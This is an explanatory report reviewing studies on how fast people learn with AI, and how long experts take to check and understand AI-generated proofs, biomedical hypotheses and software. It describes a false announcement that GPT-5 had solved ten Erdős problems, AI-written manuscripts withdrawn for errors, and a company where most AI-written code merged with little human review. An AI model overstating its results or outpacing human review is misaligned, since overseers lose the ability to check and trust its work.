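*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) tested learning directly. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it, such as writing a timer that runs while other functions are working. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, could also use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

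The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives it as 17%. The AI group was also not significantly faster. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

Averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

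| How participants used AI | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
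| Had AI write the code, then questioned it about how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who had the AI do all the work finished 4.5 minutes sooner than those who had it write the code and then asked about it, but they scored less than half as well on the quiz. The groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been keener to learn. The study gave participants little reason to learn, since the researchers paid everyone a flat fee and told them to finish as quickly as possible. The quiz also came straight afterwards, so it didn't measure how much anyone remembered later.

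This seems to conflict with the results from customer support, where the agents who followed the AI's recommendations most closely gained the most over time. But support agents get more practice. An agent reads a suggestion, uses it, sees how the customer responds, and meets a similar problem again the next day. A programmer who pasted in an answer to one of Trio's two tasks saw it work once. People can probably learn a good deal from answers they use repeatedly.

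The evidence over longer periods is mixed. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He could not observe whether they used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick rounds of debugging. Among users who had not reached the two elite competitions he studied, those who showed this pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached an elite competition, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

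One of the two competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, bans AI and supervises contestants in person. Among its newer entrants, a larger shift towards AI-style practice went with higher team scores, though the result was not quite statistically significant. Yao suggests that strong competitors use AI to support practice while many others use it to avoid practising. His data fit that explanation but cannot prove it. Codeforces does not supervise its contests, so some of its ratings may reflect help from AI.

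People can also lose skills they already have. In a 2025 study cited by Yao, doctors' rate of detecting precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance was introduced. This might not matter in a hospital that always has working AI. But if people are supposed to check AI-generated designs independently, losing skills this way reduces how much they can check, even if they learn new things as fast as before.

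### Tutors that hold back the answer

If people learn less because AI does the work for them, a system that makes them do the work should avoid the problem. *The Unresolved Tension Between AI and Learning* (Yao and Cohen, 2025) describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues tested this with high-school mathematics students. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot. Their practice grades rose by 48%, but they did 17% worse than students without AI in a later unaided exam. Another group practised with a tutor that gave hints and withheld the answers. Their practice grades also rose, and they did no worse in the exam than students without AI.

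Cohen credits the restrictions with much better outcomes, which is true compared with the ordinary chatbot. But by Yao's account, the tutor only avoided a loss. If students with the tutor did about as well in the exam as students without AI, the tutor did not help them learn faster.

In a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues, 194 physics students at Harvard learned one topic in an active, discussion-based class and another at home with an AI tutor that led them through problems step by step. The typical gain in test scores was about twice as large with the tutor, and most students spent less time on the lesson. The students did learn faster, but the trial covered only two topics, which teachers already understood and had prepared for the tutor in advance.

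Longer trials have found smaller gains. In 2014 Pane and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reported on a two-year trial in 147 American schools of Cognitive Tutor, a program that teaches algebra and adapts to each student's steps. They found no significant benefit in the first year. In the second, high-school students gained about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Teachers may have needed the first year to learn how to use the program. Cognitive Tutor is much older than today's chatbots, so a modern tutor might do better over two years.

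There is also a theoretical argument that AI cannot shorten learning very far. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that people acquire skill by attempting, failing and revising, and that looking at finished work is no substitute. Nobody learns to prove theorems just by reading completed proofs. The control group's results in the Trio experiment fit this account well. The grandmasters' results fit it less easily, since they improved after studying AlphaZero's finished solutions, but they had already attempted the same puzzles and had decades of practice.

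Even if the argument is right, an AI tutor could save students a lot of time. It could choose the attempts that teach the most, point out mistakes within seconds, and keep students from spending hours stuck on something irrelevant. But students would still have to make the attempts, and could do so only as fast as they can think, so the time needed to learn a difficult skill could shrink without approaching zero.

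Experienced people may learn more from the same tool. Yao summarises a three-month experiment in which AI improved the quality of the documents that patent lawyers drafted with it. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. If the same is true of engineers, AI could help existing experts keep up with new designs while doing little to train their successors.

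### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates that people act at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. This estimate measures how fast people act, so it is not necessarily the speed limit for human learning.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates how much information people process per second when they perform a task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, and an expert who memorises it in 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded processes about 12 bits per second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits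 per second, and the puzzle in the paper is why so little of that affects what people do.

These rates don't measure learning, since the typist may remember nothing of the text an hour later and the cube expert has no reason to remember the arrangement. The speed at which students can take in information also isn't what usually holds them back. A 500-page textbook contains about a million characters, or a million bits at one bit per character. At 10 bits per second, a student could take it in within 28 hours, but a course based on it might require 150 hours of study. Students spend most of that time practising, relearning what they have forgotten and working out what the text means.

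The number of bits people absorb is also a poor measure of how useful those bits are. The grandmasters saw only a few dozen puzzles, a tiny amount of information, and learned ideas they could use in positions they had never seen. The estimate does rule out understanding an AI-generated design by going through all of it. A one-gigabyte design file holds 8 billion bits, and if none of it were predictable, a person who absorbed 10 bits per second without sleeping would need 25 years. But engineers can learn about a computer chip without memorising the position of every transistor, so the time they need depends mainly on how short an accurate explanation can be.

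### The years before the research frontier

People can learn a lesson or a programming library in hours, but they usually need years of education before they can understand an advanced design well enough to improve on it. The burden of knowledge described earlier should lengthen that education over time.

The economist Benjamin Jones, whose laboratory model appeared in the previous section, looked for signs of this in the lives of inventors and scientists. *Age and Great Invention* (2010) found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and other noted inventors did their great work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Part of the rise came from an aging workforce. After allowing for that, Jones estimated that innovators began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the century than at the beginning, and did not make up for the late start by being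 more productive in later life. His earlier paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), found that over time ordinary inventors also became older at their first patent, worked in narrower fields and relied more on teams.

Some of the delay may have other causes, such as employers demanding longer degrees as credentials, or competition for research posts. But access to books, universities and eventually computers improved greatly over the same century, and people still took longer to reach the frontier, so better tools for learning did not keep pace with the amount there was to learn.

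A simple model shows why AI could make this much worse. Suppose the frontier of a field is K years of study away, a student covers u years' worth of today's study each year, and new discoveries add v years' worth each year. The student closes the distance at a rate of u − v, so

Time to reach the frontier = K / (u − v)

Suppose K is 8 years and u is 1. Jones's figure of eight extra years per century suggests a v of about 0.08, so the student catches up after 8.7 years. If AI makes discoveries accumulate ten times as fast, v becomes 0.8 and the student needs 40 years. If AI also doubles the speed of learning, so that u is 2, the time falls to 6.7 years. Doubling the speed of learning therefore saves about five-sixths of the time when v is 0.8, compared with about half when v is 0.08. If v exceeds u, new students never catch up.

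The model assumes that students must learn everything the AI discovers. They could instead specialise further, as Jones found inventors already do, or a new theory could replace several old ones and be easier to learn. People could also rely on the AI's results for most of a field and study only what their own work depends on.

Even if AI tutoring cut eight years of training to four, the first students to benefit would still take four years to qualify, which is longer than some of the takeoffs that forecasters consider possible.

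### How large the speed-ups are

The best-measured increase in learning speed is roughly a doubling, over a single lesson. The only larger figure is for the new support agents, who reached a given level of performance in less than a third of the usual time, but while using the assistant. No result here comes close to a tenfold increase in what people can do unaided, so the premise that people cannot learn much faster holds if "much" means ten times, though probably not if it means twice. Whether people learn faster at all depends heavily on how they use AI, and those in a hurry can easily learn less than they would have without it.

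| Study | People and period | Change | Did it measure unaided ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Professional Go players, 1950–2021 | Move quality rose sharply after 2016–17, following 66 flat years | Yes, in professional games |
| Schut and colleagues | 4 chess grandmasters, 36–48 puzzles each | 25% of puzzles correct before teaching, 47% after | Yes |
| Gaessler and Piezunka | Chess players who trained with computers | About 11 rating points a year | Yes |
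| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents, over months | With AI, two months' experience matched more than six without it | Only during outages, when some of the gain remained |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, about an hour | Quiz scores about 15 percentage points lower with AI | Yes |
| Yao | 10,419 competitive programmers, 2018–2025 | About 6% less improvement with more AI-style practice, outside elite competitions | Uncertain for Codeforces ratings; yes for the supervised contest |
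| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | High-school mathematics students | Practice grades up 48%, exam grades down 17% | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving tutor | High-school mathematics students | Practice grades up, no loss in the exam | Yes |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 physics students, one lesson each way | About twice the gain, usually in less time | Yes, straight after the lesson |
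| Pane and colleagues | Algebra students in 147 schools, two years | No significant gain in year one; 0.2 standard deviations in year two, in high schools | Yes |

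## How long people take to check and understand AI-generated mathematics and science

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study worked on puzzles that researchers had picked because they were teachable, but mathematicians who want to understand an AI-generated proof usually have to start from the proof itself. Software can check some proofs before anyone has read them, so checking and understanding are easier to time separately in mathematics than in most fields. Experts explained one famous AI-generated proof in less than five weeks, but they were still struggling to follow another about two months after its release.

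### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair includes two points.

Some longer distances occur more often in a grid. Most points in a large grid have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, four along the same row or column and eight at offsets such as 3 across and 4 up. If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, these distances become 1 and the number of pairs rises to about 6n. Some other distances occur even more often, but the number of pairs per point grows extremely slowly as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs is less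 than n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Each point in a square grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with a sequence of more complicated number systems, whose extra symmetries produce many more pairs at distance 1. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that 0.014 works. Senger (2026) points out in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that a wide gap remains between this result and the best known upper limit, which grows as n^(4/3).

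The factor n^0.014 reaches 10 only when n is about 10^71, so the result has no obvious practical use. It is valuable mostly for what mathematicians can learn from it.

### An explanation in under five weeks

OpenAI published the proof together with a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version of the argument, which the mathematicians had checked and simplified.

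No one has published a record of how long the work took, but dates in the paper set an upper limit. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, included this one in a list of ten notable open problems on 16 April. Timothy Gowers, one of Bloom's eight co-authors, recalls that they all received an email about the result on the same morning. Since Bloom still listed the problem as open on 16 April, the email must have come later, so they took at most 34 days to produce their version. One of the paper's references gives an access date of 9 May, which suggests they had begun at least eleven days before the announcement. Checking alone was faster. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to look for mistakes, writes that it "did not take long" to convince himself that the proof was correct.

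The mathematicians also understood the proof well enough to adapt it and predict where its method would fail. Sawin found that the construction needs only one prime number, where the model had used many. He also worked out why the method runs into serious obstacles in three dimensions and in a related problem about how few different distances n points can have. Others soon built on the result. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion of the best exponent that began on 21 May and a set of optimised constructions from 6 June.

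Several things made this proof easy to learn. OpenAI's staff had already used Codex, the company's coding assistant, to improve the write-up. Victor Wang, one of the nine, notes that the digested argument takes only a few pages and requires a first or second semester of graduate number theory. He thinks a somewhat longer argument would have been harder to verify, because people might have been less willing to spend time on the details. Some of his co-authors had never heard of the problem, but they already knew the mathematics the model had used to solve it.

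Gowers suggests a measure of how hard such a proof is to find, based on the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because without the hints the expert might have to try all 2^k possibilities. Here the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample", then suggest replacing the grid with other number systems, and Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short. Although the measure is about finding a proof, the length of the hints also gives an idea of how much a reader who already knows the field must learn. By that standard, experts could quickly absorb many surprising results from an AI system, as long as each one rests on a few unexpected choices. Gowers expects AI systems to go on to solve problems that look less easy in hindsight.

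Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the same experts had spent as much time looking for a counterexample as they spent on the AI's solution, they would have found one. If so, the model saved them little work on this problem once someone had suggested looking for a counterexample, and its contribution was to try an approach that nobody had a reason to assemble a team for. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to build a counterexample and failed, warns in the same paper that finished proofs tend to look obvious. His failed attempt is a reason to doubt Wood's estimate, although he worked on the problem only briefly and without the whole group.

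Bloom's answer to whether the proof improved mathematicians' understanding of geometry is "a moderated yes". The proof revealed an unexpected link to number theory but did not supply a powerful new geometric tool. Several experts told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new ideas that also help with other problems.

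### A correct proof that few people can follow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them every day. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could ever break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claimed that this could happen.

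About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, took another 17 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that mathematicians broadly agreed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. The 166-page manuscript did not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been close to a solution of his own, called it "a terribly written paper". Javier Gómez-Serrano, another specialist, thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

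In Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a language that a program can check. The program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If the check succeeds, a reader who trusts the program needs to study only the definitions and the statement of the theorem, however long the proof is.

A successful check makes it certain that step 4,000 of a proof follows from the steps before it, but doesn't show why anyone would have thought of that step or whether the same idea would work elsewhere. Mathematicians had already encountered this gap between certainty and explanation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by using a computer to go through more cases than a person could check by hand. Some mathematicians never fully accepted the result (Perera, 2026, *The Unlit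 Proof*).

Someone can also understand a proof without being certain it is correct. *Lean*, a set of slides by de Moura about the language he created, describes how the mathematician Peter Scholze asked in 2020 for a formal check of a theorem he had proved, because he still had small doubts. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

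Until recently, few mathematicians could get this kind of certainty, because producing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious", as Cook (2026) puts it in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. If an AI system can now produce one in 17 hours for a result of this size, much of mathematics no longer needs to wait for human checking.

People still have to check that the Lean code states the theorem they care about, because a mistake in one definition could produce a valid proof of a different theorem. Even a correct statement may cover less than a headline suggests. According to The Dreamers, the claimed breakdown occurs in a fluid driven by a smooth external force, which the official version of the problem allows but a casual reader might not expect.

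The code and the written proof can also differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge published a study on 6 October showing that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But the Lean check does not cover the 166 pages that mathematicians have been trying to understand, so they might spend months on a passage and then find an error that the check could not have caught.

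### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result used as much computing as around three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

People found some errors very quickly. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces the withdrawals to a sign error that ruined the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses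 or citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that figure includes only errors people happened to find early, so it is weak evidence of the true error rate.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-written math papers have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that no computer has checked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said OpenAI's own advisory group had confirmed the results, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* said the group had not endorsed them.

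People have been slower to understand the manuscripts than to check them. Infobae reports that one mathematician told a colleague he could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Another reader dismissed some of the writing as AI slop, though a third found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

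If one specialist needed two months to master each of the 372 groups, understanding the whole release would take 62 years of specialist work, or two months if 372 suitable specialists each took one group. The world has enough mathematicians for this, so the total amount of work need not cap the pace of progress. But some subjects have only a handful of experts, who may have their own research to do, and the next release could arrive before they finish. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's claim that a model resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. If that pace continued, the backlog would probably grow unless later proofs were much easier to read.

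On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework physicists use to describe the universe, exists in the strict mathematical sense. The Hindustan Times reports that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

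### Hypotheses that wait for experiments

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution often takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. People may therefore understand an AI-generated biomedical hypothesis long before they know whether it is true.

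Google's Co-Scientist reads scientific papers and proposes hypotheses. Infobae summarises an account from *Nature*, published on 24 September 2026, of how the doctoral student Anna Pertl used it to look for a way to attack MYC, a protein that is uncontrolled in most cancers. Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them. The remaining strategy reversed her laboratory's thinking. Others had tried to dissolve the clusters of proteins that activate the gene, but the system proposed gluing them together until the cell could no longer read the DNA.

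Pertl and her colleague Kalon Overholt could understand this idea the next morning. Most of their work had come earlier, when they spent almost an hour correcting the system's interpretation of the question. It had treated the protein clusters as the drug instead of the target, and as always switching genes on, although some switch them off. Without the corrections, all 108 strategies would have addressed the wrong problem. An hour is a small delay for a project that may last years, but only someone who already knew the biology could have made the corrections.

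Several weeks later, Pertl repeated the request with the time and budget limits of a doctorate, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. The surprising idea may still be right, but a student could not afford to test it. A large company might have had the money for the experiment. This is only one case, but it shows that the cost of testing can stop an AI-generated idea even after people have understood it.

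In an earlier test of Co-Scientist, researchers could check its answer immediately because a team at Imperial College London had already done the experiments. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) describes how researchers asked it how certain viruses infect bacteria without having tails of their own. Its main hypothesis, that they use tails from other viruses, matched unpublished results that the Imperial team had taken several years to reach. If the AI's answer had come first, somebody would still have needed to test it, though this might have taken less time than the original search. Nature Asia, in a summary of two papers on AI research systems from May 2026, likewise notes that the treatments one of the systems suggested would need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

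Physics can fall between these extremes, because known laws often let a computer predict how a new instrument will behave. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025) recounts how the physicist Mario Krenn set out to use software to design new experiments from basic laboratory components, an approach he and colleagues later applied to gravitational-wave detectors. A simulation might show that an odd arrangement of mirrors would pick up a weaker signal, but not which mirrors matter. Physicists can investigate by removing parts and running the simulation again, which would usually be much quicker than rebuilding a real instrument. They would still have to build the detector to discover problems that the simulation left out.

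### Whether useful results need only pass a test

Asimov Press worries that people may not be able to understand AI-generated research, partly because AI systems may begin to work in research communities of their own. They could develop concepts and ways of communicating that suit one another, leaving people with discoveries they cannot interpret. An obvious reply is that people need only test the results that might be useful. Chess players already trust programs whose moves they cannot fully explain, because the programs win.

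In mathematics, the reply seems largely right about correctness. Once a theorem has passed a Lean check, an AI system can use it in the next proof even if no person understands it. Human understanding could then fall further and further behind without limiting how much mathematics AI systems produce. Mathematicians such as James Maynard at Oxford would object that this misses much of the purpose of mathematics. He told NPR that the Navier–Stokes problem was never only about the answer, but about "the human understanding behind it". However, a correct answer may be enough for a programmer who wants a faster algorithm.

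People also don't have to absorb everything an AI system produces, as long as they can find what they need. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. As Perera points out, its database grew in 2022 to more than 200 million structures, far more than any laboratory could examine. But a biologist who studies one protein can look it up and ignore the rest.

The reply is weaker where tests are slow, because understanding helps people decide what to test. Suppose one in 100 AI-generated hypotheses is correct and each takes six months to test. A laboratory that picked at random would need about 100 tests, on average, to find a correct one. If its scientists understood the hypotheses well enough to discard most of the bad ones, so that one in ten of the rest were correct, they would need only about ten tests. Thinking about each of the 100 hypotheses for a week would take them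 about two years, but they would avoid about 90 tests, which would take 45 years one after another, or nine years if five ran at once.

AI systems can do some of this sorting, as Co-Scientist did when it rejected 107 of its own strategies. Whether they can replace people in this work depends on what they know about real laboratories. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* observes that the underlying models lack tacit knowledge, the skills scientists learn through years of practice and failure and find hard to put into words. As long as that is true, experienced scientists will save time by judging ideas before anyone tests them. This advantage may shrink as robots run more experiments and AI systems learn from the results.

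A test also covers only the conditions that people thought to include. A drug may pass every trial and still harm patients who take it with a medicine that the trials never combined it with. Someone who understood how the drug works might have predicted the harm. The worry about legibility is therefore strongest for designs that are expensive to test or that fail rarely but badly, and weakest for results that a machine can check completely.

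Asimov Press proposes better explanations as a remedy, including AI systems built to explain discoveries to people. The unit distance proof gives some support for this, since people edited it with AI help into a version that experts could read. OpenAI has said that it will improve the exposition in future releases. No study seems to have measured how much faster mathematicians learn from a proof when an AI system has rewritten it for them, though such an experiment would be fairly cheap.

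### How typical the famous cases are

The table gives the dates for the main cases and for an embarrassing episode in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected right away that the model had only found published papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

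| AI result | When it appeared | When people or software checked it | When someone could explain it | People named as working on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems | October 2025 | Bloom corrected the claim almost at once | Explanations already existed in older papers | Bloom |
| Unit distance disproof | Announced 20 May 2026 | Before the announcement | Before the announcement, within 34 days of experts hearing of it | 9 authors of the companion paper |
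| Navier–Stokes solution | Found 5 September 2026, announced 8 September | Lean check finished about 17 hours after the solution | Experts were still trying after about two months | No count available |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | Lean versions for about 42% of main results | Varies; at least one specialist could not follow a paper | No count available |
| Yang–Mills proof | Announced 26 October 2026 | Still unconfirmed in early November | Proof not public in early November | Committee of 5 physicists |
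| Co-Scientist's MYC strategy | July 2026 | No laboratory test reported | The next morning | Pertl and Overholt |

These cases are not typical of AI-generated research. The unit distance problem was so well known that OpenAI could gather nine leading mathematicians, including a Fields Medalist, to study one short proof. Even then, they did not all do the same work, and Gowers says he lacks the background in number theory to assess the proof in detail. An equally good proof of an obscure theorem might wait years for a single reader. Litt says his own field has so few specialists that arguably every problem in it gets too little attention.

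Fame can also bias the record toward longer times, because famous problems tend to be hard and their solutions may take longer to understand than an ordinary result that would interest a working engineer. The Navier–Stokes proof ran to 166 pages and came out in a rush, amid a dispute over credit. Two months of confusion about it would be a misleading guide to how long people need to understand a modest improvement to a known method.

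OpenAI also chose what to publish. Sutherland wants the company to release the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, and Wood points out that people who read about a celebrated success do not see the many times an AI system has claimed a proof and been wrong. The table omits the time people spend rejecting those false claims. A Lean check could remove much of that work in mathematics. In fields without an equivalent, experts could spend more hours on plausible mistakes than on learning from discoveries.

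## What happens when AI-written software outruns human review

A computer can check a formal proof completely, but few programs come with a precise statement of everything they should do. Software firms have therefore relied on programmers to read one another's code before releasing it. They also record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and how long it waited, which makes software the best-documented case of AI systems producing designs faster than people can study them. One company whose records researchers have examined in detail doubled its output per developer, and it avoided a backlog by accepting many changes with little or no human review.

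To change a shared program, a programmer submits a *pull request*, which contains the proposed change and usually a description of it. A colleague reads it, may ask for corrections, and approves it before someone merges it into the program. Much of this work is learning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2013 study in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main challenge. Code review speed is therefore a reasonable, if imperfect, measure of how fast people can learn what someone else's design does.

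### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit use of its AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

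The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. These figures alone don't show how much of the increase AI caused, because other things changed at the same time. Comparing AI users with non-users would also be misleading, because the developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive.

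He and colleagues therefore used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed over the same months. Suppose a developer's output rises by 30% after she starts using AI, while that of colleagues whose use of AI did not change rises by 10%. The estimated effect of AI is the ratio of the two, 1.3/1.1, or an increase of about 18%. The design is "staggered" because developers started at different times, so the researchers aligned each person's record to the month that person started instead of the date of the announcement. The method assumes that without AI, both groups would have changed at the same rate. Adopters' output had been flat relative to their colleagues' before they started, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

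A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and then kept growing. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the total gain reached 46% at April 2026 levels of use. In a month-by-month version, which controls less strictly for company-wide trends, the gain was 51% after three months, 55% after six and 99% after nine. With two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet started, the average gains were 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. They are confident that AI raised output, but not about how much.

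The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The researchers could not measure how much the added code accomplished. They regard the company as close to a best case, but even there the gain in code repositories created before 2022 was only 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones.

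### Learning the tools and reviewing the code

The records contain evidence on how fast people learn to use AI tools and how fast they review what the tools produce. These two speeds had very different effects.

Most of the gain in output came as developers accumulated experience with AI, not when they first started. If learning accounted for all of that growth, developers needed about nine months to learn enough to double their output, and output still rose during that lag. But nine months is a poor estimate of how long people take to learn the tools, because the AI models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate better tools from more skilful users. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code, so some of the link between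 use and output may come from higher output increasing use.

Reviewing sped up much less. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table combines these rates with the growth in volume to show roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

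| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With written comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed therefore rose about ninefold. Reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, but the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer wrote only about 11% more of them on average. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if people could study only a limited amount of code each month and approved the rest quickly, though a silent approval may also follow a careful reading that found nothing to mention.

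If the company had kept written comments on 39% of pull requests, and its reviewers had commented on no more than they actually did, it could have handled about 167 pull requests instead of 310. Output could then have grown only as fast as the company found reviewers. The company avoided this limit by giving each change less human attention.

Delays also grew as volume rose during 2025. The slowest tenth of pull requests took longer and longer to get from the first piece of code to a merge, and the threshold for that group peaked at about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026 because more changes bypassed the reviewers and merged faster. Among pull requests that received written comments from a person, the same threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge, so the reviewers had not caught up.

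After their first human review, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same developers. They may have been more complicated in ways the researchers could not measure. As argued earlier, review delays show people holding back growth only if the backlog keeps rising. In this case, the backlog might well have kept rising if the company had not changed the rules.

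### Whether reviewers elsewhere are falling behind

One company could be unusual, so *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Similarly, 47% said they fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". The response rate was only 9%, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer.

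Most people who used AI to review code said it made their reviews better and faster, but they were slightly more likely than non-users to report difficulty keeping up. This may be because people with heavy review loads turn to AI for help.

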